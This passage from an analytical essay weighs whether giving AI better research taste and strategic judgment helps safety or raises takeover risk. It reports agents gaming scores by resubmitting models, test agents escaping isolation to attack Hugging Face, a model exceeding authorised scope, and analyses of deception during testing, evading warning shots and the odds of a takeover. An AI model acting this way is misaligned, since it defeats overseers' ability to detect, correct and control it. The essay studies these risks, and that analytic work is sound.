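Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They tried to guard against bias by publishing the reviews and logs, and by repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent made many of the same mistakes, although it used up its budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research. Models stronger than the ones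 they tested may already do better.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI progress may not need open-ended research of this kind. Companies might make a lot of progress by having agents try thousands of small changes and keep the ones that raise a score. If so, taste would limit progress less than the two rejections suggest.

### Whether the loop can feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires that three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

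- how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows, which they put at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much AI capability rises when software efficiency improves, which they put at about 6.5
- how much research effort rises when AI capability rises, which nobody has measured well

The condition therefore holds if each one-point gain in capability makes AI research more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Capability here is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so moving from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

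Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that is 16 points lower and whose effect on engineers' productivity wasn't clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true number further below the threshold. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on related grounds, including its sample size and the difficulty of getting people to give well-calibrated estimates of their own productivity. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new point has probably been rising. METR also faulted Anthropic's argument for overlooking the chance that AI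 could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Research can still speed up below the threshold, but the speed-up wouldn't keep growing by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues name "lack of taste" as one reason why human labour could hold back the feedback loop in AI research, but they leave modelling it to future work. Their reasoning about "growth spurts" helps show why it could matter. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 units, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting the cost of that process tenfold lowers the total from 100 to 55, and eliminating it would lower the total only to 50. Progress surges and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to verify, and suggest that it might lag in less definite abilities such as vision and taste.

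If judgment is the part of AI research that AI can't yet improve, better judgment could turn a temporary surge in progress into a lasting one. The bottleneck argument for AI wisdom then also counts against it, because the scarcer good judgment is in AI companies, the more a little of it would speed them up. An advance in judgment might therefore speed up research more than an ordinary advance in coding, and could fail even the relative test, which only requires it to be better than general AI progress.

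### Taste in safety research

AI safety researchers choose experiments too. An AI with better research taste could help them find ways to make AI systems honest or detect hidden aims, which would reduce risk. Some evidence suggests that automation can help with this work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known kinds of misbehaviour to fix, including deception, flattery of a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours while sharing results with four other agents. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and they also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times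 larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and they covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score.

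In Chen and colleagues' study, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. When a test takes half an hour and gives a clear score, trying many ideas can replace choosing well. The study is therefore good evidence that automation helps with safety problems people already know how to measure, but weak evidence that better taste would help with them.

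Taste should matter more where tests are slow or the score is unreliable. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment long and expensive. They worry that safety may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest, among other remedies, an AI that forecasts whether a method will work before anyone runs it, the same kind of sorting as in the example of the 1,000 ideas.

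The strongest reason to think that better judgment would favour safety is that safety researchers looking for a rare or well-hidden fault often have no test score to tell them whether a change worked. An AI that guesses well without one would be worth more to them than to capability researchers, who often have such a score and can get by with brute search. But some capability experiments are expensive too. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a company can't try hundreds of ideas at full scale.

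AI judgment is also harder to rely on where nobody can check the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that important parts of safety research are vague and hard to supervise. Even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything, its work on these parts could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers could then release a dangerous system believing it to be safe. In capability research, a mistaken idea usually shows up as a disappointing score, so AI judgment is easier to correct there.

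How companies divide their resources also affects which research benefits most. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in one sample week in July, Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research. A tool that improves the value of every experiment equally will therefore add much more to other research than to safety research. The company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing many chips. The 12% figure also suggests that automated research at Anthropic leans somewhat more towards safety than its research as a whole, though the data cover only one week at one company.

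### If everything speeds up together

Suppose these differences cancel out, and better taste speeds up safety and capabilities work equally. The ratio between them would stay the same, but there would be less time for everything else.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous after 100 units of capabilities work, and that companies now do 10 units of capabilities work and 2 units of safety work a year.

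| | Years until AI is dangerous | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 10 | 20 |
| Both go twice as fast | 5 | 20 |
| Capabilities go twice as fast, safety 1.5 times | 5 | 15 |
| Capabilities go twice as fast, safety three times | 5 | 30 |

If safety research and other AI research speed up equally, researchers finish the same amount of safety work by the time it is needed. But elections, court cases and treaty talks don't go faster because researchers choose better experiments. A legislature that takes four years to pass a law might have time for two laws without the speed-up, using the second to correct mistakes in the first, but only one with it. Cunningham and colleagues list this institutional lag among the downsides of rapid progress, and also mention that a sudden jump in capability leaves less time to put safeguards in place.

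The last row is harder to judge because safety researchers finish 50% more work, but institutions still lose five years. Whether that is safer depends on the main danger. Extra research could help a lot against an AI that hides its aims, but very little against a government that wants an automated army, because the remedy there is mostly law.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that using up easy software improvements early could make the later transition gentler, which partly answers the concern about speeding up AI research. But their argument applies better to ordinary algorithmic progress than to research taste, because taste that keeps improving would speed up the later stage as well.

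People who build AI wisdom would be responsible for only part of any speed-up. OpenAI is already trying to build an automated researcher, and every AI company has a strong commercial reason to make its AI better at choosing experiments, so much of the harm from better research taste would happen anyway. An outside group would be responsible for more of the speed-up if it found a general method for improving judgment that the companies had missed, because the companies would adopt it.

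### Does skill at policy or ethics carry over?

The worry about speeding up AI research would matter much less if advising on treaties or moral questions had nothing to do with picking experiments. The two do require different knowledge, since someone can understand how arms inspections work, or why some philosophers would give rights to digital beings, without knowing which training method to try. Feedback also comes at different speeds, because researchers may get an experiment's results overnight, while it may take twenty years to learn whether a treaty worked.

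However, advising on policy and advising on research seem to require some of the same skills, such as estimating how likely a plan is to work, noticing when a question rests on a bad assumption, and abandoning a failing approach. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were weak at judging when a problem was solved and at backtracking. A training method that fixed those weaknesses in policy planning might well fix them in research. Developers who train a model to give better ethical advice could therefore unintentionally make it a better AI researcher.

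One argument that better judgment would carry over to AI research is that AI abilities have tended to rise together, which Alexander gave as one reason for forecasters' repeated mistakes. But they rise together because companies train larger models on more data, which improves many abilities at once. That pattern doesn't show that training a model to give policy advice would make it better at choosing experiments.

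The model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper allows for either answer. It separates "narrow" capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI progress. If skill at policy advice were entirely broad, improving it would not affect that feedback. Cunningham and colleagues call this division a strong simplification, though, and they expect some spillover from narrow to broad. The question here is whether broad capabilities also spill over into narrow ones, and a model can't settle that by assumption.

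Kirgis and colleagues' agents offer a little evidence that skill at finding faults doesn't easily transfer to directing research. The AI reviewers could identify what was wrong with the drafts, but the agents that received their comments couldn't use them to produce a better project. Similarly, an AI that is good at finding faults in a government's plan might be no better at directing research. But the agents may have failed because they used the advice badly, in which case a better adviser would still have helped a human researcher.

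Forecasting is a more likely route for transfer, because predicting whether an experiment will work is a forecast. But the systems that do well on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup answer questions about the world at large, often using current news or a market price. There is no news coverage of the result of an experiment that hasn't been run. General habits such as starting from past success rates should carry over, but skill at finding relevant articles probably won't.

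To test directly whether wisdom training improves research taste, developers could train one copy of a model on policy or ethics questions and give a second copy the same amount of unrelated training. Both copies would then rank a set of proposed AI experiments whose results are known to the testers but not public. If the first copy ranked them better, that would be evidence of transfer, and the size of the gap would show how much the wisdom training helped. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran such a test, since they studied existing research agents without training them further.

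Nobody has measured this, but the answer probably depends on how developers improve the AI's advice. They can improve an adviser by giving it good sources, a clearer way of showing its reasoning, or a panel of existing models whose answers it combines. None of these changes the underlying model, so they add little to AI research unless somebody reuses the same software to pick experiments. Training a new model to plan better in general is much more likely to improve its research taste as well. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes restricting AI that can automate AI research while encouraging AI for forecasting, policy and ethics, which depends on developers being able to keep the two apart.

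## Would strategic skill make a misaligned AI more dangerous?

An AI adviser without research skill could still be dangerous, because the skills that make it a good adviser could also help it act against the people it advises. A misaligned AI with poor strategic judgment could do a lot of damage, but it would probably struggle to take and hold power against people trying to stop it. Arguments that AI could take over the world therefore tend to assume that the AI is good at strategy.

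### Why a takeover needs strategy

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the six are improving its own intelligence, strategizing (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition), manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money.

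The other superpowers would bring an AI resources such as money, computers or weapons, but it would need strategic skill to decide which to acquire first and how to keep people from noticing. An AI that was superb at hacking but poor at strategy might empty a thousand bank accounts in one night and have the money frozen by morning.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. First, researchers build an AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. Second, the AI does most of the improving and develops whatever superpowers it lacked. Third, it makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative. Fourth, it acts openly. The third stage depends most on strategic skill. The scenario also suggests that weak strategic skill might not hold an AI back for long, since an AI that is good enough at AI research could give itself the skill.

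Bostrom also describes a "wise singleton", an agent that has no opponents, is patient and is savvy about risks to its existence. He thinks it would need only modest abilities to take over much of the reachable universe, and that human intelligence would be enough. "Wise" here means almost the same as it does for Cotton-Barratt, and neither sense requires good aims.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that much more intelligence would bring much more power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance, but Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be far cleverer than people without being in charge of them, just as an elephant is far cleverer than a mouse but doesn't rule it. If he is right, better strategy would add little to the danger unless the AI also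 had money, computers or people willing to act for it.

### Three conditions for a dangerous system

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more careful version of the argument. He is concerned with systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
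- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. It could say what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could.

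Strategic judgment would help a system meet all three. Carlsmith lists strategy among the tasks that bring power, and a planner can't be good at long-term strategy without understanding how power works.

A decision aid might still not meet the planning condition. Carlsmith says a language model that writes an excellent business plan when asked doesn't meet it unless the model is choosing its words to promote some objective of its own. But he also says a system that can only answer questions could count as an agent. So limited access to the world would not by definition make an adviser safe, and an adviser with its own objectives could pursue them through its advice.

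In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that the AI must care about results far enough ahead for power to be worth having. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to gain extra computing power and then use it. He thinks many useful tasks are similarly short, and that people could get a lot of useful work from systems that don't meet the conditions. He gives helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio as examples of tasks that would need a longer view. People want strategic judgment for tasks like these.

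### Carlsmith's estimate, premise by premise

Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probabilities below are his. The last two columns draw on his reasons, but he doesn't make those assessments.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Effect of better AI planning | Effect of better human judgment |
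|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% | raises | little |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | raises | may lower |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | raises | lowers |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | probably raises | lowers |
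| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | raises | lowers |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | little | little |

Multiplying the six numbers gives a probability of about 5% that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

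The third premise covers deception. A system that plans well and wants people to use it has a reason to behave well during tests, so a dangerous system could look as good as a safe one. Carlsmith puts this premise at only 40%, partly because deception requires a specific set of incentives and people will be looking for it. Better human judgment also makes the premise less likely, by helping companies resist a profitable system whose behaviour they can't predict.

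Much of Carlsmith's doubt about the fourth premise comes from two reasons: he expects people to see smaller failures first and react to them, and he thinks the systems may have limited abilities and short time horizons. Better long-term planning undermines both reasons. The effect isn't certain, because a patient AI might also avoid a damaging attempt that was likely to fail.

Strategy matters most for the fifth premise. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith stresses that this is far from the loss of all human power. To go from causing that much damage to taking all human power, an AI would have to keep winning after the whole world knew about it.

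Suppose, for illustration, that better AI planning raised premises 3, 4 and 5 to 50%, 75% and 60%. The total would rise from 5% to 11%. If AI planning instead stayed the same but better advice helped people lower those premises to 35%, 50% and 30%, the total would fall to 2.6%. If both changes happened and their effects simply multiplied, the total would be 5.6%. An advance in strategic judgment that helps both people and misaligned AI can therefore leave the risk almost unchanged, and modest differences in either effect determine whether the advance passes the absolute test.

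Carlsmith told readers not to take his numbers too seriously. His estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise. He also warned that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the result when many probabilities are multiplied together, and that most of the people he discusses these issues with already worry about them.

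In May 2022, Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new figures for the premises. One way to get close to that total is to treat the first two premises as certain: that people can build such systems, and that they have strong reasons to. With his other numbers unchanged, this gives 9.9%.

### When seizing power is worth it to the AI

An AI that could take power wouldn't necessarily try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay from 2024, Carlsmith assumes that an AI attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. His 2025 essay compares the AI's best option for "going rogue" with its best option for behaving well. A simple way to write the comparison is that the AI goes rogue if

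*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *C* > *N*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *S* is how good success would be by its own standards, *F* is how good or bad failure would be, *C* is how much it minds what it would have to do along the way, and *N* is the value of its best honest alternative.

With *S* at 100, *F* at −50, *C* at 10 and *N* at 20, the AI goes rogue only if it thinks it has more than a 53% chance of success. Strategic skill raises its chance of success. It may also lower *C* by helping the AI find a route that involves fewer of the things it objects to. If *C* falls to zero, the threshold drops to 47%.

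Good judgment also makes the AI's estimate of *p* more accurate. An AI that overrates its chances might make an attempt when the true chance of success is 5%, while one with better judgment would see that it would probably fail. Good security therefore deters a skilled strategist better than a poor one, as long as the security holds.

People could prevent a takeover attempt without making the AI's aims perfect by making success less likely, making the honest alternative more attractive, or training the AI to object strongly to certain acts. Carlsmith compares this to how societies reduce crime, both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks discussions of AI safety have focused too much on the extremes of relying entirely on an AI's good aims or entirely on restraints.

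These mixed methods fail if one AI can take over the world easily, in many different ways. The risk of failure would hardly deter such an AI, because it would almost certainly succeed, and it could choose a path that avoids anything it objects to. So even a weak preference for power would be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks an AI could plausibly gain this position if capabilities rise very fast, but he hopes people can prevent it.

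Carlsmith's hope rests partly on other AI systems, which could monitor the strongest one and strengthen the security around it. The danger therefore depends partly on how good an AI is at strategy compared with everyone who might oppose it. Strategic tools for the defenders could lower *p* even while the AI's own planning improves. But the defenders' AI systems may also be misaligned. Carlsmith warns that they could join forces against people, or independently stop following instructions. The AI that plans a company's defence might also deliberately give it misleading advice.

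### How far ahead AI can plan

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, and it doesn't mean the AI succeeds half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third or so.

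Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has run short of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. By May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A working day or two is still far from the years that a takeover plan might need, and the trend may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will get there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases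 and appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

Work inside companies also seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of task that AI could handle in real work with forecasts based on benchmarks. In the OpenAI data, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. His comparison depends on what the companies chose to publish, and he says Anthropic has not released data of the same quality.

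METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes strategy difficult. Most are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a computer scores it. A general planning a campaign has no such score to go by and faces an enemy trying to spoil the plan.

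In November 2026, METR published results that come closer to testing judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence on capabilities relevant to AI research. METR's update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI companies improve their models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard where success is vague or slow to confirm.

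Neither of those tasks involves an opponent. Games do, but skill at a game may not carry over to the outside world. AlphaGo can plan in Go, but Carlsmith notes that it models nothing beyond the board. AlphaStar carries out complex plans over long matches of StarCraft, a war game, and he left open how much it chooses moves for their long-term consequences. A more informative test would have AI run a simulated business for several years against rivals that adapt to it. A system that did well there might still lack strategic awareness, since it might know nothing about power outside the simulation.

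On this evidence, AI is weak at the skill most needed for a takeover. That is reassuring for now, but a project to build AI wisdom would aim to improve that same skill. In this respect, a coding tool could be safer to advance than a strategic adviser, because AI is already good at coding and further improvement there would do less to supply the missing skill.

### Mistakes that give warning

A misaligned AI with poor judgment may give itself away. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak system misbehaves and people notice and correct it. His examples include lying, escaping from a contained environment, using resources without permission and tampering with its own reward, the signal developers use to train it. He would rather see such misbehavior early, while the systems are easy to control and researchers have time to respond.

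Better planning would make the warnings rarer even if the AI's aims didn't improve, because a better planner can predict what people will catch. Developers might then conclude that the earlier trouble came from low intelligence and has gone away. Penalising an AI for lying could add to the problem, since it may learn to avoid only the lies that developers would detect. Carlsmith also suggests that an AI's understanding of the benefits of power may be closely related to its understanding of what it would lose by getting caught. If so, AI might misbehave openly only for a short time, or not at all.

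A misaligned AI's patience makes people safer only if developers can find its fault before it acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clumsy AI tries to seize power at once and has a 2% chance of success. If it fails, developers find the fault and fix it, so the risk is 2%. A skilled AI with the same aims waits for an opportunity that would work half the time. If such an opportunity has a 20% chance of ever arising, the risk is 10%. But if developers study the AI's internal workings while it waits, and have a 90% chance of finding the fault before the opportunity comes, the risk falls to 1%.

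Warnings also help only if people act on them. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. Less cautious companies may keep using a system that others have found dangerous, which pressures the others to do the same. On the other hand, people have held back from human cloning, and they reduced their use of nuclear power after well-known accidents. Better human judgment would help most here, since a warning does little good if people misread it.

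Relying on clumsiness would be unwise, though. A clumsy AI that can send emails will probably make a small first mistake, but if it runs a country's power stations, its first mistake could be a disaster. Early errors are therefore a safeguard mainly while AI systems are weak. Cotton-Barratt's worry that smart action will outpace wise action is more serious for powerful systems, since an AI could do irreversible harm that doesn't serve even its own goals.

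### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

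An AI with a secret long-term plan would have had good reasons to avoid this attack and its consequences, even though the scale of the agents' cooperation looks like strategy. The agents attacked a real company to learn about a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents within about a week of the break-in and later paused some of its training for two weeks. The incident also resembles the warning shots Carlsmith describes, since the agents got around their isolation, gained access without permission and took an interest in how they would be scored.

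However, "too little judgment" could mean either that the agents had no regard for the limits OpenAI had set or that they failed to foresee that people would find out. If developers improved only the agents' foresight, the next break-in might be harder to notice. Training that made the agents respect limits would help, but it would change their aims more than their strategic skill.

The other case ended before the model's public release. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. That outcome alone fits two explanations. The model may have misunderstood what it was permitted to do, which better judgment would help to correct. Or it may have understood and gone ahead anyway, in which case better judgment could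 make the behaviour harder to catch.

The shelving is better evidence about how people respond. Carlsmith's third premise depends on a misaligned system looking attractive enough to use, but here the company gave up a release after tests revealed a problem. Carlsmith hoped for this sort of correction when he gave his fourth premise a 35% chance of being false. Both incidents became known because the systems misbehaved openly, so they can't show how common well-hidden misbehaviour is.

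### Would a wiser AI hold back?

Cotton-Barratt hopes that a wiser AI would stop before a takeover that it would later regret. Whether it would regret one depends on what it wants. An AI that cares about patients might conclude that it should seize control of a country's hospitals. With better judgment, it might foresee that doctors would resist, treatment would suffer and nobody would trust it again, and so leave the hospitals alone for the patients' sake. An AI that wanted only to control as many computers as possible would have no such reason to stop, and better judgment would just improve its timing.

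Carlsmith sees no reason to expect intelligent beings, as they understand more, to come to share a goal just because it is right. If developers program an AI to lose at chess, he argues, greater intelligence won't lead it to try to win instead, even after it learns what people mean by "right". He also notes that clever, strategic people have committed many atrocities. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might find it useful to cooperate, but warns against relying on this where AI is much more powerful than people, since it may then gain little by being kind to them.

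The hope is therefore reasonable for an AI whose aims are mostly good but confused, and weak for one whose aims conflict with human interests throughout. Nobody knows which kind of misalignment will be more common. If most misaligned AIs have aims close to what their developers wanted, wisdom could prevent more takeovers than it enables. Developers could improve the odds by checking an AI's aims before improving its long-term planning, though the checks are least reliable for an AI that already plans well enough to deceive its developers.

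### Losing control without a strategist

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over society's main systems until the result is an existential catastrophe. Each step could look sensible to the people who took it. A company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might let AI handle its cases because it makes fewer mistakes. Eventually, nobody with the power to change course would have a reason to listen to ordinary people.

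*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic needs. It classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many actors, with no single defining event. Carlsmith's 5% estimate doesn't cover this danger, because his premises concern AI systems that seek power. Someone who thinks gradual loss of control is the greater threat should therefore worry less about AI's strategic skill than his calculation suggests.

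*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is questionable, because people losing their jobs and influence might vote for limits on AI long before they lost the ability to impose them. But they would have to see what was happening while their votes still counted, and each loss might be too small to provoke a response.

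This is the kind of large-scale error that AI wisdom should help people avoid. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection, regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence. A good forecasting tool could warn a government that it would soon depend more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from wages, and so have less reason to serve its citizens.

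Better AI judgment could also speed up the loss of human control. People still make many decisions because AI is not good enough to make them, especially where success is hard to measure. If an AI adviser became reliably better than the officials it advised, a government might question whether it still needed them. Its ministers could stop practising the judgment they would need to overrule the adviser, even if the adviser never sought power.

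## Can people rely on advice they cannot check?

A minister who has lost the skill to overrule her adviser is in trouble only if the advice is bad, but she needs a way to tell whether it is. Advice helps when it is accurate and its users can tell that it is. A careful minister may ignore accurate advice if nobody can tell that it is accurate, and false advice that looks true may leave her worse off than having no adviser.

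### What people can score

Suppose one adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and another 60% of the time. The worse adviser has about a 0.1% chance of matching or beating the better one over 100 questions, but a 36% chance over five.

Researchers could compare AI with superforecasters because an AI forecaster can answer 100 questions about prices and elections in a few months. Advice about AI treaties is harder to check, because a government might make only five big decisions about them in a generation, and nobody sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Some questions have no outcome that could show whether the advice was right.

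| Question | When people learn the answer | What they can check before then |
|---|---|---|
| Will oil cost more next month? | In a month | The adviser's score on hundreds of similar questions |
| Would this treaty make war less likely over 20 years? | After 20 years at best, and then only for the choice they made | Its assumptions and its forecasts of early steps |
| Should digital beings have rights? | Perhaps never, as there is no agreed test | Whether the argument holds together |

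The hope for AI wisdom mostly concerns questions like the last two.

### Delaney's case against "wise" AI

Cotton-Barratt's essay competition drew 90 entries, and Oscar Delaney won one of the smaller prizes for "Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'", which attacked its premise. As AI Impacts summarises it, his argument runs as follows:

1. Wisdom is best understood as intuition more than careful reasoning. Otherwise the word means little more than "good thinking".
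2. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, so other people have to take them on faith.
3. The first AI systems with broadly human-level abilities must be transparent, and people must be able to check their reasons for any action they propose.
4. Developers should therefore prefer AI that reasons carefully to AI that dispenses wise sayings nobody can inspect.

Imagine that two AI advisers both recommend against signing a treaty that would let inspectors visit data centres. The first says it seems like the kind of deal that fails. The second says inspectors would need eight weeks to get visas, while a company could move its chips in two weeks. An official can check the second answer with a few phone calls, and might even save the treaty by getting the visas issued faster. The first adviser might be the better judge of treaties, but its answer gives the official nothing to check, so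 the official can only accept or reject it.

David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the judges, took Delaney's side in his response to Rudolf Laine's prize-winning essays. Laine links wisdom to "amortised optimisation", which means solving a problem by applying past experience instead of searching through the options afresh. Much inherited know-how works this way, and Manley gives the example of an arrow-making method refined over generations. He thinks it is wise to keep the method if you understand that many people have improved it and that you are unlikely to do better from scratch, but superstitious to copy whatever your ancestors did without asking why. The stored experience may be the same in both cases, so he thinks the wisdom lies in the open, deliberate reasoning about when to trust it.

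Manley also separates two aims that the competition had combined. One is to improve human thinking, which doesn't require a wise AI. A program that maps the arguments in a philosophical debate could do it. The other is to build AI that reaches wise conclusions on people's behalf. After reading the entries, he was more optimistic that such AI is possible and more hesitant about whether anyone should want it. He adds that if people insist on seeing the whole chain of reasoning, the AI's output will improve their own thinking too.

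### Does the objection reach wisdom as avoiding large errors?

Cotton-Barratt's definition of wisdom doesn't mention intuition, so an adviser that avoids disasters by setting out its assumptions and testing them would count as wise. Delaney does not object to such an adviser, and he concedes that he is arguably moving the goalposts. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, liked Delaney's challenge but wanted a fuller version to ask what the organisers found appealing about wisdom, and whether some part of it was still worth promoting.

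So the objection fails by definition, but it still has some force in practice, because people often sense a large error well before they can say what is wrong. An AI trained on a great deal of history might have good hunches of this kind. They would be useful as warnings, since an official who hears that something is wrong with a plan can look for the fault before acting. Thane Ruthenis, another prize winner, thinks that wisdom stored as instinct can in principle be made explicit with enough effort. An AI could do that work after having the hunch, and people could then judge its explanation, though there may not be time for this in a fast crisis.

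Large errors are also rare, which makes it hard to tell who is good at avoiding them. Suppose an adviser has guided 20 major decisions without a disaster. An adviser with a 14% chance of disaster on each decision would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of matching that record, so the record can't rule out a risk that high.

Delaney is right to demand reasons that people can check, but meeting that demand would not remove all the risk. In the bed-net example, an inspector who checked the steps one at a time would have approved the health ministry's whole plan. To notice that the ministry had stopped trying to prevent deaths, someone also had to compare the last step with the first. The reasons an AI gives may also not be the ones that produced its answer. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, who wrote about AI advice for governments, list this among the faults that make current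 systems poor advisers.

### Tools that mislead without anyone noticing

The research group Forethought uses "epistemics" to mean how people work out what is true. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will soon do much of the work of building tools for this, so anyone with enough computing power could build strong ones quickly. Forethought expects the hard part to be making sure that the tools track the truth and that people trust the right ones.

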